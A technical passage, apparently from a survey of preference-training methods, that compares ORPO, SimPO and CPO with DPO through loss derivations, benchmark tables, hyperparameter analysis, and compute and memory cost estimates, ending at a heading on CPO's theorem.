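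An experiment on the amount of SFT data fits this account. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied each preference loss to them and to the base model. With 5–10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores, well above what they achieved from the base model. A model is more likely to learn the form of an answer than new knowledge from so few examples. However, the experiment reused settings tuned for the full-data model, which may have put the base model at a disadvantage.

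Preference pairs are also scarcer than demonstrations. UltraChat has more than three times as many training examples as UltraFeedback, and single-stage ORPO can't train on an answer without a dispreferred one to pair it with, unless the developer turns off the penalty for that example. The extra data made little difference in these experiments. At β = 1, two-stage ORPO scored about 24.8% after SFT on UltraChat and 24.1% after SFT on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. Scarcity would matter more in a specialized field with many good examples and only a few hundred comparisons.

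### Comparisons with unequal data or tuning

Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that ORPO gave better results from an SFT model than from a base model. They report no scores for the base-model runs. Their SFT model had also been trained on UltraChat, so the improvement could come from the additional data. This may be why their finding differs from the table above, where ORPO with its SFT term gained nothing from a prior SFT stage on the same data.

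Their published ORPO scores come from this arrangement, with an SFT stage first and the SFT term still in the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO reached 12.2% with Llama 3 8B and 14.7% with Mistral 7B, compared with 18.2% and 15.1% for DPO. The Llama score is close to the 13.4% that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured for the same arrangement on a similar model. These figures are therefore a fair test of the published ORPO loss after SFT, but they probably understate how well its odds-ratio penalty works alone.

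Hong and colleagues used the same preference data for both approaches in their experiments with small OPT models. Single-stage ORPO beat SFT followed by DPO on the largest of these models, but the DPO runs kept β at 0.1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β on UltraFeedback, the best values were 0.01 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The best values may have been different for the smaller OPT models, but the fixed β makes it hard to attribute ORPO's wins to the single stage.

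Most later researchers have kept the two stages. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes applying preference optimization after SFT as common practice because it improves stability and performance. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) cites earlier experiments as evidence that stable preference training requires an SFT model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still puts base models through both stages. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) prepares 24 SFT models to start its comparisons from, though it also includes runs from off-the-shelf models without this step. These choices show what researchers expect to work but add no independent evidence that two stages are better.

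### When a single stage is still reasonable

For a developer who will do only one training run on a set of preference pairs, ORPO is a better choice than SFT on the preferred responses. In the controlled test, the ORPO model scored more than twice as high as the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, and ORPO also beat SFT in all of Hong and colleagues' earlier small-model comparisons.

Training in a single stage saves less computation than it appears to. Single-stage ORPO did best after two epochs, so it trained on four responses for each pair. One epoch of SFT followed by one epoch of ORPO's penalty trains on three, because SFT uses only the preferred response. A single stage does simplify tuning, since there is one learning rate to choose and no intermediate model to select. That can matter on a small budget. Each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took 3 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, but all their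 experiments together used about 651 GPU-days.

The case is less clear when data are scarce. With SFT on only 1–5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO and SimPO, so a reference model may be most useful when the SFT model is weak. But those ORPO runs omitted the SFT term, the part of the original loss that might help most in that situation. A developer who wants to preserve a model's arithmetic ability has a separate reason to keep the term. Otherwise, a short SFT stage is usually practical, since about 10,000 demonstrations bring most of the benefit of a full one.

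## SimPO: average log-probability as the reward, with a target margin

SimPO has neither a reference model nor the SFT term that CPO and ORPO keep. Its loss depends only on the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response. Meng and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Princeton, released it in May 2024. In their experiments, SimPO beat DPO, CPO and ORPO by several points on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute much of this improvement to a reward that matches how a model generates text, though their experiments support the method better than they support that explanation.

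### The case for rewarding average log-probability

Meng and colleagues argue that training should directly reward average log-probability because generation approximately follows it. Their main evidence is that, on nearly half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, average log-probability gave the opposite ranking. SimPO removes this mismatch by definition, because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant.

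Average log-probability is less closely tied to generation than this argument implies. Beam search, which builds several candidate responses in parallel, often uses the average to choose among them, and researchers use it to score the options in multiple-choice tests. But chat models rarely generate text this way, and neither did the models in the SimPO experiments. On Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose one possible first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best next token 0.3, while another has a probability of 0.4 and its best next token 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first path because it starts with the more probable token, even though that path's geometric mean probability per token is 0.42 and the other's is 0.60.

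Meng and colleagues generated the AlpacaEval 2 answers by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. They set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.9, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's unadjusted probabilities do. At a temperature of 1, sampling produces each response as often as its total probability implies, regardless of its average log-probability. Suppose training has moved the example pair to average log-probabilities of −1.0 for the 20-token preferred response and −1.8 for the 10-token dispreferred one. SimPO's reward now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. But the total log-probabilities are −20 and −18, so at a temperature of 1 the model would still produce the dispreferred response about seven times as often as the preferred one.

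This objection has limits, because a model almost never reproduces either response in a training pair word for word. A high average means that the model assigns high probability to most tokens in a response, so rewarding it could still teach habits that good responses share. *MDPO* (2025), which applies preference training to mathematical reasoning, repeats the claim that generation approximately maximizes average log-likelihood. The approximation is good enough if models that rank pairs better by average log-likelihood also write better answers.

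### Building the loss

SimPO starts by replacing DPO's implicit reward with the scaled average log-probability:

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

The Bradley-Terry model then gives a loss of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). With β = 2, the rewards in the original example pair are −2.4 for the preferred response and −2.0 for the other, a difference of −0.4, and the loss is 0.913. Dividing by length replaces the reference model's partial correction for length. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which later proposed a different reward margin, gives the same reason for dividing by length.

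The other change is to subtract a target margin γ, a positive constant that is the same for every pair:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

With γ = 1.6, the expression inside σ becomes −0.4 − 1.6 = −2.0, and the loss rises to 2.127, compared with 0.644 for DPO. Like CPO's preference term, SimPO's loss does not measure how much the policy has improved on the reference model.

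If both total log-probabilities fall by 10, DPO's loss stays the same and the losses of CPO and ORPO rise, but SimPO's loss falls from 2.127 to 1.313. The preferred response now has the higher average, −1.7 against −2.0. The loss falls because the preferred response is longer, so a fall of 10 lowers its average by less. If both averages fell by the same amount, SimPO's loss would not change, so it does not discourage the fall in either case.

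Meng and colleagues present SimPO as a modification of DPO and acknowledge that it needs a more rigorous theory. Çağatan and Akgün later derived SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### The gradient

Write u for the expression inside σ. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the chain rule gives

∇L_SimPO = −β s [ (1/|y_w|) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ], with s = σ(−u).

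A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the preferred response's average log-probability and lowers the rejected response's with equal strength, βs. In the example, u is −2.0 and s is 0.881, so the strength is 1.76. The corresponding weight in DPO was 0.475, because the pair is ranked correctly by a small margin under DPO's objective but badly under SimPO's.

DPO gives every token's log-probability equal weight in the update, so a long response contributes more than a short one. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that long responses can dominate DPO training for this reason. SimPO gives both responses in a pair the same total weight and divides it equally among each response's tokens. In the example, each of the 20 preferred tokens gets a weight of 0.088, and each of the 10 dispreferred tokens gets 0.176.

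This has a side effect when both responses begin with the same words. DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel exactly on those words, but SimPO's pushes leave a net downward push of 0.088 per shared token because the dispreferred response is shorter. If the preferred response were shorter, the net push would be upward. SimPO therefore makes shared openings more or less likely depending on the lengths of the responses, regardless of their quality.

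### What the target margin does

The loss uses β and γ together, so γ is easiest to interpret as a ratio. The expression inside σ reaches zero when the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the other's by γ/β. For β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the required gap is 0.8, which means that the typical token probability in the preferred response must be e^0.8, or about 2.2, times that in the dispreferred one. These are the values that Meng and colleagues chose for each model:

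| Setup | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Training doesn't stop at the target. When a pair reaches it, the loss is still 0.693 and the weight s is 0.5. What γ changes is how quickly the push fades as the gap grows, as these values of s for β = 2 show:

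| Gap in average log-probability | s with γ = 0 | s with γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the example pair) | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The margin makes the push about one and a half times as strong on the example pair and about four times as strong on a pair with a gap of 1.5. Most of its relative effect is on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

Meng and colleagues trained models with different values of γ and measured each one's ranking accuracy (the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher reward) and win rate on AlpacaEval 2. As γ increased, accuracy rose, while the win rate rose at first and then fell.

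The rise in accuracy is what one would expect from a wider margin in any classifier. If training separates preferred from dispreferred responses by a large gap, a similar held-out pair can deviate somewhat and still be ranked correctly. The later fall in the win rate probably reflects how the policy widens the gap. An average log-probability can't exceed zero, so a preferred response at −0.5 can gain at most 0.5, while a dispreferred one can fall without limit. With a large γ, the policy therefore relies more on making dispreferred responses less probable, and preferred responses can lose probability too where the wording overlaps. Meng and colleagues did find that a larger γ lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses, and they warn that this can end in degeneration.

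These results also weaken the original argument for SimPO. Ranking accuracy here is based on average log-probability, which generation supposedly follows. If matching that measure were enough, the models with the highest accuracy should have written the best answers, but they did not.

The best settings also vary considerably between tasks. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a β of 1.0 worked best for chat training with two Llama models and 2.0 with Mistral 7B. For mathematics training with Qwen 2.5 models, the best β was 20, and the best γ/β was 0.8 at 7 billion parameters but 0.05 at 14 billion. Some researchers still reuse the original values. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), for example, compares its method with SimPO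 on Qwen and Gemma models at β = 2 and γ/β = 0.8, tuning only the learning rate.

### Four training setups

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setup. For the Base setups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat and then did preference training on UltraFeedback. For the Instruct setups, they started from the developers' own instruction-tuned models. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from these models and used PairRM, a small reward model, to select the best and worst as the preference pair. All preference training lasted one epoch.

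The table shows win rates in percent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2. The paper reports two different scores for CPO in three rows, so the table omits those scores. For example, CPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Base appears as 10.8% in one place and 12.3% in another.

| Benchmark and setup | Before | CPO | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
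| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | – | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | 1.3 | – | 7.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct | 12.6 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-Base | 3.3 | – | 10.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-Instruct | 22.3 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

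On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and the best competitor in each setup by at least 3.6 points. The strongest competitor overall was R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO. The raw win rates have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead over DPO was large in both Base setups but only 1.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

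CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, but its answers were about 50% longer. Arena-Hard has no length penalty, so Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours long answers. CPO's results on AlpacaEval 2 with the same model fit that suspicion. CPO's raw win rate was 28.8%, higher than DPO's 24.9%, but its length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's.

SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, although they were slightly shorter on Llama-3-Instruct. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently above its raw one. That holds in three of the four setups, but on Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled rate was lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%.

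The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 as the grader, DPO and SimPO received identical scores in all four setups, between 7.3 and 8.0 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark having only 80 questions and grading one answer at a time.

The tuning may have favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, plus two values of β and six of γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO. A full grid would have 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The lowest β they tried for DPO was 0.01, and later experiments got better results with lower values.

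### Does the gain come from dropping the reference?

SimPO differs from DPO in its length normalization and target margin as well as in having no reference model. To separate these changes, Meng and colleagues removed each addition from SimPO and, after questions from other researchers, added each one to DPO. The scores are again win rates in percent:

| | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct |
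|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Length normalization is the most important part of SimPO. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text and scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. This is the overcompensation for length described earlier, and the gradient makes it worse. When the preferred response is shorter, its total log-probability is usually higher from the start, so the loss is already small and the policy learns little from the pair. Most of the training signal then comes from pairs in which the longer response is preferred. As expected, Meng and colleagues found that when the preferred response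 was shorter, the trained model gave it a lower average log-probability than the dispreferred one.

The target margin γ added 4.7 points on Mistral-Base and 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the chosen value was very small. It did not help DPO. Zhao and colleagues found the same on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO's win rate fell steadily as they increased the margin. They conclude that γ in SimPO substitutes for the reference model. SimPO has the same loss as length-normalized DPO with a reference model that gives every preferred response an average log-probability exactly γ/β higher than its rival's.

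The cleanest test of the reference model's effect compares length-normalized DPO with SimPO at γ = 0, since the two losses differ only in the reference term. On AlpacaEval 2, the version with the reference model scored 4.2 points higher on Mistral-Base but 9.2 points lower on Mistral-Instruct. Length normalization alone brought DPO to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost level with the full SimPO loss. DPO's reward still depended on a model that plays no part in generation, so the mismatch between reward and generation can't have hurt it much in that setup.

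The result on Mistral-Instruct is harder to trust. Preferred and dispreferred responses had similar lengths in that dataset, and when the lengths in a pair are equal, dividing by length has the same effect as choosing a smaller β. With a well-chosen β, length-normalized DPO should then perform about as well as ordinary DPO, apart from the effects of length varying between prompts, but it scored 5.1 points lower. An unsuitable β could explain much of that drop. If it does, the 10.4-point gap between length-normalized DPO and SimPO is weak evidence about the effect of the reference model.

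Zhao and colleagues added length normalization to DPO and searched for a new β. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate after three epochs from 41.88% to 44.27%, but SimPO still led with 48.40% when GPT-4 was the judge. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, length-normalized DPO was slightly ahead, at 61.37% against 60.90%. Because the ranking depends on the judge, these results are weak evidence that either loss is better.

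Developers can use length normalization while keeping the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training with length-normalized DPO at β = 5 and cites the length bias of summed rewards as the reason.

### Stronger preference labels

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiments with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, choosing the best and worst answers. They raised SimPO's β to 10 and its γ to 3, for a required gap of 0.3. Their results, in percent, were:

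| | AlpacaEval 2 with PairRM labels, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM labels, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM labels, raw | Arena-Hard with ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 30.9 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 28.2 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |

The better labels raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 9.0 points and DPO's by 7.9. Both gains exceed the 5.5-point gap between the two methods in the new results. The methods had equal raw win rates, and SimPO's length-controlled lead came from answers that were about 11% shorter. That is an advantage for users who want concise answers, but the headline score might suggest a broader improvement in quality. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model and the preference data are strong.

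Adding an SFT term to SimPO in this setup lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, though it helped with arithmetic. The same effect may partly explain the lower chat scores of CPO and ORPO, which both include an SFT term.

The one-epoch comparison by Zhao and colleagues used the same starting model, source of prompts and reward model as the results in the table, but its DPO and ORPO models scored more than 10 points lower and its SimPO model about 6 points lower. Implementation and tuning can evidently change a method's score by more than the difference between SimPO and DPO. Training for three epochs narrowed that difference, raising DPO's score by 5.7 points while SimPO's barely changed.

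In September 2024, Meng and colleagues applied SimPO and DPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, and DPO raised it to 67.8%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 59.1% and DPO 58.9%. They also submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model, and was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters at the time. Voters therefore preferred the SimPO model to the original, but the DPO version wasn't included, so the votes can't establish that SimPO beats DPO.

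### Independent comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons generally found that SimPO's advantage over DPO was smaller or less reliable. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for each method on Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO led DPO by 0.83 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.5 on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlapped. On that model and Mistral 7B, DPO did best with a β below the range in the SimPO paper, so weak baselines may account for part of the original lead. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of eight methods on Mistral 7B, but on mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 7B it averaged 28.9%, against 30.2% for DPO. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found a clearer advantage on two instruction-tuned models. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.3% against DPO's 23.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 26.7% against 21.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.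 On OLMo-7B-SFT, a weaker model that started at 4.5%, SimPO reached only 5.2%, while DPO reached 9.0%. SimPO worked best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate, β and margin they tried, which suggests that larger updates from this loss harmed the model.

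## What dropping the reference model saves, and where these objectives are used

All three papers give efficiency as a reason to drop the reference model, but their figures differ widely. According to *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, DPO needs twice the memory and twice the processing time. *ORPO* counts four forward passes (the computations that turn a text into token probabilities) per batch for DPO and two for its own method. Meng and colleagues measured the savings in their Llama-3-Base setup on eight H100 GPUs, where SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation.

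### The cost in time

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4. The policy needs both passes, or about 6 operations, while the frozen reference model needs only the forward pass. The reference model therefore accounts for about 2 of DPO's 8 operations, or 25%, even though it doubles the number of forward passes.

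The reference model's share of the computation is smaller when a trainer saves memory by discarding intermediate results, called activations, and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputing them adds another 2 operations for the policy and none for the reference. The share is larger with LoRA, because the backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights and takes only about 2 operations.

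| Calculated operations per parameter and token | Policy | Reference | Reference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Full training with recomputation | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| LoRA | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| LoRA with recomputation | 6 | 2 | 25% |

The calculation ignores communication between GPUs and other overheads, but its range includes the 20% that Meng and colleagues measured. Recomputation is common, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the TRL library, lists it as on by default. The reference model doesn't double the time in any of these cases. It would do so only if forward passes were the only computation, as they are when a model scores text without training on it.

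At a saving of 20% per run, 15 SimPO runs take as long as 12 DPO runs. But the SimPO paper's full grid has four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO, so tuning the target margin thoroughly can easily take more computation than dropping the reference model saves.

### The cost in memory

Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The 16-bit weights and their gradients take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 4 each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to 128 GB. A reference model needs only its 16-bit weights, which add 16 GB, or about 11% of the combined 144 GB.

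This is close to the measured 10%, though the match may be partly coincidence. Activations also take up memory, which lowers the reference's share. The share also depends on how the software divides the models among GPUs. If it splits the policy evenly across eight GPUs but puts a complete reference model on each, every GPU holds 16 GB for each model, so the reference doubles the memory needed before activations.

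The claim in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* also fits its own experiments better than it fits full training. The ALMA-R run trained only 12 million LoRA parameters on top of 13 billion frozen ones. The frozen weights take about 26 GB at 16 bits, while the trainable ones need only about 0.2 GB even at 16 bytes each. Loading a second full model for DPO would nearly double the total, although DPO doesn't need a second full model when training with LoRA.

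### Two ways to keep the reference cheaply

If preference training starts with new LoRA adapters, the small matrices that LoRA trains, switching them off recovers the starting model exactly. A trainer can therefore keep one copy of the large weights and run it with the adapters on as the policy and with them off as the reference. This saves nearly all the extra memory a separate reference model would need, but still requires the extra forward pass.

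ALMA-R is slightly more complicated because its starting model already had adapters from supervised fine-tuning. Switching them off would give the model from before that stage. A trainer could instead keep a frozen copy of the old adapters and swap it in for the reference pass. The copy's 12 million parameters would take 24 MB at 16 bits, about a thousandth of the memory for a second full model.

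The other method also works with full training. In a fixed dataset, each response's log-probability under the frozen reference model is constant, so a developer can compute all of them before training, store them, and remove the reference model from memory. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, its open family of models, on 271,409 preference pairs. Storing two 4-byte numbers per pair takes about 2 MB, compared with 16 GB for the reference model.

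*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on those models, describes using this technique for DPO on the 70-billion-parameter version, where a 16-bit reference model would take 140 GB. The developers also ran the preferred and dispreferred responses through the model separately instead of together, which reduces the memory needed for activations. In a check on Llama 3.1, the two changes together barely changed the training loss. The second change doesn't involve the reference model, so it would also save memory with SimPO.

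Precomputing the reference values saves operations only when a developer uses the same pairs more than once, because the reference model still has to process every response once. Over three epochs with activation recomputation, ordinary DPO takes 30 operations per parameter and token, DPO with stored values takes 26, and SimPO takes 24. The stored values remain valid when β or the learning rate changes, so a developer can reuse them across tuning runs. Over 12 one-epoch runs, the reference model's share of operations falls to about 2%.

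Meng and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference passes separately, but wrote that this was "not standard practice". TRL now offers this precomputation as a setting, which is off by default. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users can't combine it with streamed datasets, a reference model that is updated during training, or Liger Kernel, a set of optimized GPU routines. Hugging Face credits Liger Kernel with cutting memory use by 60%. If that figure holds, users who have to choose between precomputation and Liger Kernel would usually save more memory with Liger Kernel. Precomputation is also impossible when the policy generates new responses during training, because the reference model can't score them in advance.

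### What a single stage saves

ORPO can also save the separate SFT stage. The same arithmetic gives the total cost of a complete recipe for one preference pair, assuming that both responses have the same length and that SFT uses only the preferred one:

| Recipe | Operations | Operations with recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one epoch | 12 | 16 |
| ORPO, two epochs | 24 | 32 |
| SFT, then SimPO, one epoch each | 18 | 24 |
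| SFT, then DPO, one epoch each | 22 | 28 |

One epoch of ORPO takes a little over half as much compute as SFT followed by DPO. Two epochs, which worked best in the controlled comparison of one-stage and two-stage training, take slightly more than SFT followed by DPO. Either way, the developer doesn't have to store an intermediate model.

### Support in training libraries

TRL supports all three objectives but no longer gives them the same status as DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's March release, divides its trainers into a stable group, which includes SFT and DPO, and an experimental group, with ORPO as the example. The library's overview page, *TRL*, marks the CPO trainer as experimental too. SimPO has no trainer of its own, so users run it as an option of the CPO trainer, with the weight of CPO's SFT term set to zero, according to Hugging Face's CPO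 documentation. Hugging Face's *Experimental* page warns that anything in the experimental group may change or disappear in any release, and advises against relying on it in production.

Hugging Face decides whether to move a method into the stable group by weighing how much people use it against how much work it takes to maintain. In March 2026, the next candidates were KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled as good or bad, and several methods for training a model on another model's outputs. Hugging Face later dropped the experimental label from KTO but kept it for CPO and ORPO. This suggests limited demand for CPO and ORPO, but it isn't a judgement on how well they train models. PPO, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, is also labelled experimental.

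The March announcement also compares TRL with other libraries. It lists these methods for training on preferences:

| Library | Preference methods |
|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, SimPO, IPO and others |
| OAT | DPO, SimPO, IPO, XPO |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL |
| OpenRLHF, torchtune | DPO only |
| veRL, PRIME-RL, PipelineRL | None |

The libraries in the last row concentrate on reinforcement learning, often with rewards from automatic checks of mathematical answers or code. Hugging Face describes this focus as the field's latest shift, after a period when DPO and its variants made reinforcement learning look optional. The torchtune entry may reflect dropped support for SimPO, since PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss* documents a SimPO loss in an earlier version, adapted from TRL's CPO trainer. The comparison leaves out some libraries, such as ModelScope's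 Swift, whose *RLHF* guide lists ORPO, CPO and SimPO among its "DPO-type algorithms".

The DPO trainer in TRL's stable group offers a length-normalized loss, which Hugging Face credits to the SimPO paper. Developers can therefore use length normalization, the most important part of SimPO, while keeping the reference model.

### Tülu 3 and later open recipes

The developers of Tülu 3 made the same choice after testing SimPO. They trained an early SFT version of their model on UltraFeedback with several methods and compared average scores across their benchmarks:

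| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO, better of two runs | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
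| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model, and both SimPO runs scored about 3 to 4 points below it. The developers used β and margin values that Meng and colleagues had published for Llama 3 models, but two runs at one learning rate are a weak test. Scores for length-normalized DPO varied by more than 10 points across runs, and its worst run scored below SimPO. Lowering its learning rate at β = 5 raised the score by 2.7 points, and the developers didn't report trying a lower rate for SimPO. The Tülu 3 benchmarks also cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, whereas the original evidence for SimPO came mainly from chat.

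*Tulu 3* reports using length-normalized DPO because it was simpler and faster than PPO. In a later comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. Removing the reference model would have saved far less. The final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight H100s, or 80 GPU-hours. A 20% saving would be 16 GPU-hours, compared with the 520 GPU-hours used in the reinforcement learning stage that followed.

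*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later tested SimPO more broadly on the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The preferred responses came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The researchers searched over four combinations of β and γ and two dataset sizes. SimPO raised the average benchmark score of 57.2 by 5.2 points, about 1 point less than DPO did. SimPO can therefore improve this kind of model with suitable data and settings, and the gap of more than 4 points in the earlier test probably overstates its disadvantage.

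Several later projects have nonetheless followed the Tülu 3 recipe. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites Tülu 3's recommendation and applies length-normalized DPO to eight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. It sets β to 5 for seven of them, the value Limite 1B's developers also used. It wrongly describes ordinary DPO as "inherently length-normalized".

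SimPO and ORPO appear more often in research on specific applications. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested DPO, SimPO, ORPO, IPO and KTO on emotional support dialogues, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. All five worked, and some scored higher than DPO. The researchers kept the general training settings from DPO and adjusted only those specific to each algorithm, so the comparison may slightly favour DPO.

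Efficiency is only sometimes the main reason for choosing SimPO. *SteadyThought* (2026), which addresses models that abandon promising lines of reasoning too early, presents SimPO mainly as a remedy for DPO's sensitivity to length, with the missing reference model as a secondary benefit. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) uses SimPO to avoid the memory and computation a reference model requires. With SimPO alone, the model sometimes stopped following the instructions in its prompt, so the researchers added a cross-entropy term, the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. The result resembles CPO with length normalization and a target margin. It still needs no reference model, and the added term requires almost no extra computation if it uses the preferred responses, because SimPO already computes their probabilities.

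## Dropping the reference as preference training against a uniform prior

Removing the reference model saves computation, but it also changes the goal that the loss describes. One way to see the change is to treat a loss without a reference model as DPO with a special one, which gives every possible response the same probability U. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, because it favours no response before the data come in. The expression inside DPO's sigmoid becomes

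β [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log U] − β [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log U] = β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x).

The two copies of log U cancel and leave CPO's preference term. On this reading, CPO still has a reference, but it contains no information about language.

### The theorem behind CPO

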